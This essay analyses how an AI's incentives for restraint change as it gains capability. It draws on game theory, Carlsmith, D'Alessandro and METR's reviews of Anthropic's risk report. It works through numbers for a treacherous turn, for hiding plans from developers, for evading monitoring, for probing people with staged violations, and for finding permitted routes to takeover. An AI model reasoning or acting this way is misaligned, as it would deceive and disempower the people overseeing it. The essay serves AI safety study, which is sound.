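Someone who keeps her promises by rule has less reason to do so as her judgment improves. But the reason may never disappear, because more capable agents tend to take on harder problems. A chess program that looks twice as far ahead still can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it continues to judge positions by rough rules.

Kate's difficulty also fades if an agent can change its motives at will, though the famous anonymous donor's remains. An agent that can edit itself can also deal more easily with preferences that shift over time. Ulysses had to be tied to the mast, but such an agent could delete its liking for the song. Even a very capable agent's edits can go wrong, because small errors can build up over a long series of them. An edit also locks in whatever the agent wants at the time. Today, Strotz's impatient chooser wants to wait for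 the 15, but tomorrow she will want the 10, so if she edits herself tomorrow, she will make her impatience permanent.

### Measurement error and successors

Better estimates do not always make an agent less prone to the optimizer's curse, because a more capable agent also considers more options. With 10 worthless options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option seems to be worth about 1.5. If the agent halves its errors but searches 1,000 worthless options, that figure is about 1.6. An agent that corrects its estimates for this bias can address the problem without restraining its optimization.

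The gap between a proxy and the real goal becomes more dangerous as an agent grows more capable, because a stronger optimizer finds ways of raising the proxy that nobody had tried when the proxy still worked. The agent's own reason to stop does not grow with the danger, and an agent whose only goal is the proxy never had such a reason. In the off-switch game, the reason to defer to a human shrinks as the agent becomes more confident in its own judgment, so an overconfident agent stops deferring even as its mistakes become more serious.

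Salib argues that an AI has reason to fear its successors because they may not share its goal. This reason may at first grow stronger as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that can achieve more alone gains less from a successor, so it must be surer that the successor will share its goal. But the reason disappears once the AI can reliably pass on its goal.

### When the other side can't retaliate

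Even a perfect calculator may need other people's trust, unless it is powerful enough to do without them. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described an extreme case, in which rational creatures lived among people but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment." Hume thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, and the creatures would have no right to keep anything people wanted.

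Gauthier's theory has a similar limit. *Morals by Agreement* argues that it is rational to accept constraints toward others because everyone can expect to benefit from cooperating. Gauthier accepted that this leaves out animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. Hume's creatures at least have a claim to kindness, but a purely self-interested agent has no kindness to appeal to, so it has no reason to restrain itself toward the weak if it has nothing to gain from them.

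A repeated game shows when restraint stops benefiting a strong agent. Suppose a strong agent and a weak one play repeatedly, with a 90% chance of another round after each one, so they can expect 10 rounds in all. In each round the strong agent gets 2 if it holds back and 3 if it takes what it wants. Once the strong agent has taken something, the weak one punishes it in every later round, reducing its payoff by *h* each time.

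Holding back is worth 10 × 2 = 20. Taking is worth 3 in the first round and 3 − *h* in each of the 9 further rounds the agent can expect, or

3 + 9 × (3 − *h*) = 30 − 9*h*.

Restraint therefore pays only if *h* is at least 10/9, or about 1.11.

| Harm the weak side can do per round (*h*) | Value of taking | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 20 |
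| 0 | 30 | 20 |

The first row is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player punishes by refusing to cooperate. If the chance of another round is *δ*, the threshold is 1/*δ*. The threshold is lower for a more patient agent, but never below 1, because the agent gains 1 in every round by taking. Even a strong agent that cares a great deal about the future will therefore exploit a partner who can do it less than 1 unit of harm.

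Growing capability can reduce *h* even if the weak side doesn't change. The agent may learn to defend itself, or to make what it used to trade for. It may also learn to avoid detection. If *h* is 2 and the weak side notices each theft with probability *c*, restraint is better for the agent only when *c* is at least about 11%.

Detection appears to be getting harder for AI developers, who often look for trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity instead, which could raise *c*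 again.

The weak side may also have allies. Hume thought that men, when united, were strong enough to dominate women completely, but that women could usually win over enough of them to break up the alliance. Similarly, a powerful AI might face other AIs that are just as strong, and some of them might refuse to trust an agent that had betrayed people. Their reaction would count as part of *h*. But they might equally join in the betrayal and share the gains.

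Uncertainty also helps the weak side. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that *h* is 0 and a 50% chance that it is 2.5. The average is 1.25, above the threshold, so the agent should hold back even though the other side may well be harmless. But the agent also has a reason to find out which value is right, perhaps by testing how people respond to small violations that look like accidents.

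### Waiting for the right moment

An agent that expects to become more powerful can compare breaking a constraint now with breaking it later. Suppose that taking control from its developers is worth 1,000 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and cooperating permanently is worth 100. If an attempt would succeed 5% of the time today, it is worth only 50, so the AI cooperates. If the chance will rise to 60% in five years, and there is a 30% risk that the developers replace the AI before then, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 420, so the AI's best plan is to cooperate for five years and then try to take control.

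For those five years, it would act just like an AI that meant to cooperate permanently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the eventual change of behavior a "treacherous turn." The AI's reason for restraint today is also a reason to hide its plan, since developers who learned of it would retrain the AI or switch it off. It might even have reason to help catch other misbehaving AIs if that would earn it more trust.

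Impatience would make such an AI easier to catch. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, cooperating may be worth only 20 to it, and an attempt worth 50 becomes the better choice despite a 95% chance of failure. A run of clumsy attempts by weak systems would give people a warning that they wouldn't get from a patient system.

People who expect the balance of power to shift have a reason to act while they still can. An AI that foresees this may gain by committing now to restraint that will last after it becomes powerful, as Miller and colleagues' paperclip maker does when it rewrites its goal. Such restraint can survive the shift because it no longer depends on what others can do to the AI.

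### Limits on actions

Developers can also try to train limits into an AI rather than rely on it to derive them from its goal. Restraint that an agent derives from its goal ends as soon as it stops serving that goal. A trained limit need not serve the goal, so it could hold even when breaking it would succeed, but the agent's other aims then give it a reason to get around the limit.

Carlsmith defends an approach of this kind in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote when he was about to join Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue roughly the following in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives. Such an AI will most want a world that people consider worthless, and a superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create it.

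Carlsmith agrees that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would probably be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely rather than AIs that could be trusted to run the future. For that purpose, an AI's ultimate goals matter less than whether it rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. In his view, even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over to achieve them.

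He describes an AI's incentives by four things: how satisfied it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue, how averse it is to the steps that going rogue would require, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power. As the AI grows more capable, its fear of failure weakens because failure becomes less likely. Greater capability doesn't directly weaken its aversion to the steps themselves. An agent that refuses to lie because lying is wrong has the same reason to refuse whether or not anyone would find out.

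Such an agent doesn't try to minimize lying either. In Carlsmith's example, it may refuse to tell a lie now even though refusing will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. He applies the same idea to instructions: the AI should ask whether an action follows its instructions, so if it is instructed to shut down, it should, even though it will then follow no more instructions.

Carlsmith's case for tolerating strange motives rests on the difference between recognizing something and maximizing it. An image classifier can reliably identify cats it has never seen, even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from a human's. That difference would matter much more if someone searched for the image the classifier rates as most catlike. Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty," which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the AI uses schmonesty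 only to reject options, and the two concepts agree on the options it encounters, it can be as safe as an AI motivated by honesty.

The comparison with cats is weaker when the AI is searching for a way past the filter. Suppose each dangerous plan has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. An agent that thinks of 10 such plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that passes. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The agent is choosing the most effective plan that schmonesty allows, even though nobody is maximizing schmonesty.

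### The nearest permitted route

Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two biggest for his approach. If an AI has a strong reason to reach a goal and a rule blocks one route, it may take the next best route that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose, for example, that training has made the AI in the earlier example so averse to lying and to breaking into computers that doing either counts as a loss of 950.

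| Route | Chance of success | Penalty | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to its overseers | 60% | 950 | −350 |
| Break into their computers | 50% | 950 | −450 |
| Persuade people to hand over control | 30% | 0 | 300 |
| Cooperate | – | 0 | 100 |

The AI won't lie or break in, but it will persuade people with carefully selected truths. If it were less persuasive, with only a 5% chance of succeeding that way, the attempt would be worth 50 and the AI would cooperate. The same rules are enough to make the weaker AI cooperate but not the stronger one, even though neither breaks them.

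Carlsmith points out that this worry applies even to an AI with impeccable human virtues, which might find a takeover that those virtues permit. The worry is greatest when an AI has a huge number of routes to power, so he wants developers to restrict its opportunities as well as its motives. Removing some routes can help even if others remain.

His other main problem is how much weight to give a limit. In the table, the penalty for lying has to be above 500 to make cooperation the better choice, or above 900 if lying were certain to succeed. A strong temptation can outweigh a penalty that is too small, but too large a penalty may make the AI useless, because it will avoid saying anything that has a slight chance of counting as a lie.

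*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for limits that no benefit can outweigh, so that an AI will refuse to use some means whatever its goals turn out to be. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, partly because an AI could become obsessed with them. However, he thinks people might accept the downsides of an absolute ban on killing everyone and taking over.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) explains why such bans are hard to write. Nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such chance would forbid nearly everything. If the ban applies only above some probability, it gives the AI no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts when it has no other option, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and the other human extinction.

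A probability threshold also permits some plans that are likely to cause a disaster. Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of a disaster. A plan of 100 steps, each with an independent 0.9% chance, has about a 60% chance of causing at least one. An AI that checks each step separately will carry out the whole plan. In an online comment on his argument, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI is prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering."

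### Moral rules that are not safe

D'Alessandro's main argument is about AIs that follow their rules sincerely. He argues that such an AI can be moral without being safe, or the reverse. He discusses deontology, the family of moral views on which some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than how good their results are. It looks like a natural source of limits for an AI because many versions put great weight on not causing harm. But an AI with excellent principles may still be dangerous if those principles have unexpected consequences, and a rude, dishonest chatbot that only a few careful researchers can talk to is safe but not moral.

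Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, though it might be permissible to kill one to save a million. D'Alessandro applies this to having children. Anyone who is born will experience some pain as well as some pleasure. If causing someone to exist counts as causing their pain, and only far greater benefits can justify causing harm, then having children is wrong unless the good in a typical life far outweighs the bad.

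An AI that accepted this would not have to attack anyone, because on the most common view a deontologist should avoid doing wrong herself but need not prevent wrongs by others. But some philosophers hold that an agent should commit a smaller violation now if that is the only way to stop itself from committing more later. If the AI also accepted this second view, and expected people to use it or a later version of it to help create 10²³ new beings, it might conclude that it should first disable the 10 billion or so people alive today.

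A weak AI with these beliefs could do little more than refuse to help or switch itself off, but a powerful one could act on the conclusion. Several steps in the argument are disputed, and a developer could avoid the problem by not training an AI on this version of deontology. D'Alessandro argues that adopting respectable moral rules is not enough to make an AI safe. When people reach a horrifying conclusion, they usually take it as evidence that a premise is wrong, and he doubts that anyone can rely on an AI to do the same.

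He therefore thinks that safety should come first when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that extinction is permanent, while people can usually undo a safety measure. This reason favors training AIs to accept correction over training them to act on a moral theory. Carlsmith recommends something close to this.

Trained limits also have to hold when an AI creates successors. Carlsmith notes that an AI averse to lying might build another AI that lies for it. He suggests treating this as one more kind of rogue behavior, which a good enough set of limits would rule out.

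### Does the training carry over?

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. First, developers get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't succeed in going rogue. Second, they make sure it isn't faking its good behavior. Third, they learn enough about how training carries over to predict what the AI will do when it could succeed. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. The third step is hard to test because developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

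Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike those it was trained for, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith replies that the change could be more gradual. Developers might increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, train and test it at its new level, and then give it more freedom. Its new situations would then differ less from those it was trained for, provided that developers finish this training and testing before giving it more freedom.

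Experiments show that some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a temptation. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised test scores but did not improve the results of separate audits.

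*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. These results are encouraging, but a larger model does not necessarily have many more ways to gain power, and the researchers chose these problems because they were already easy to measure.

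The overall record is less reassuring. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

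If training doesn't fully explain why current models are safe, their limited capabilities may explain much of the rest. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

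The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

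Limited capability is a reason for confidence only while it lasts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models' capabilities and tendencies could both change suddenly as the models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
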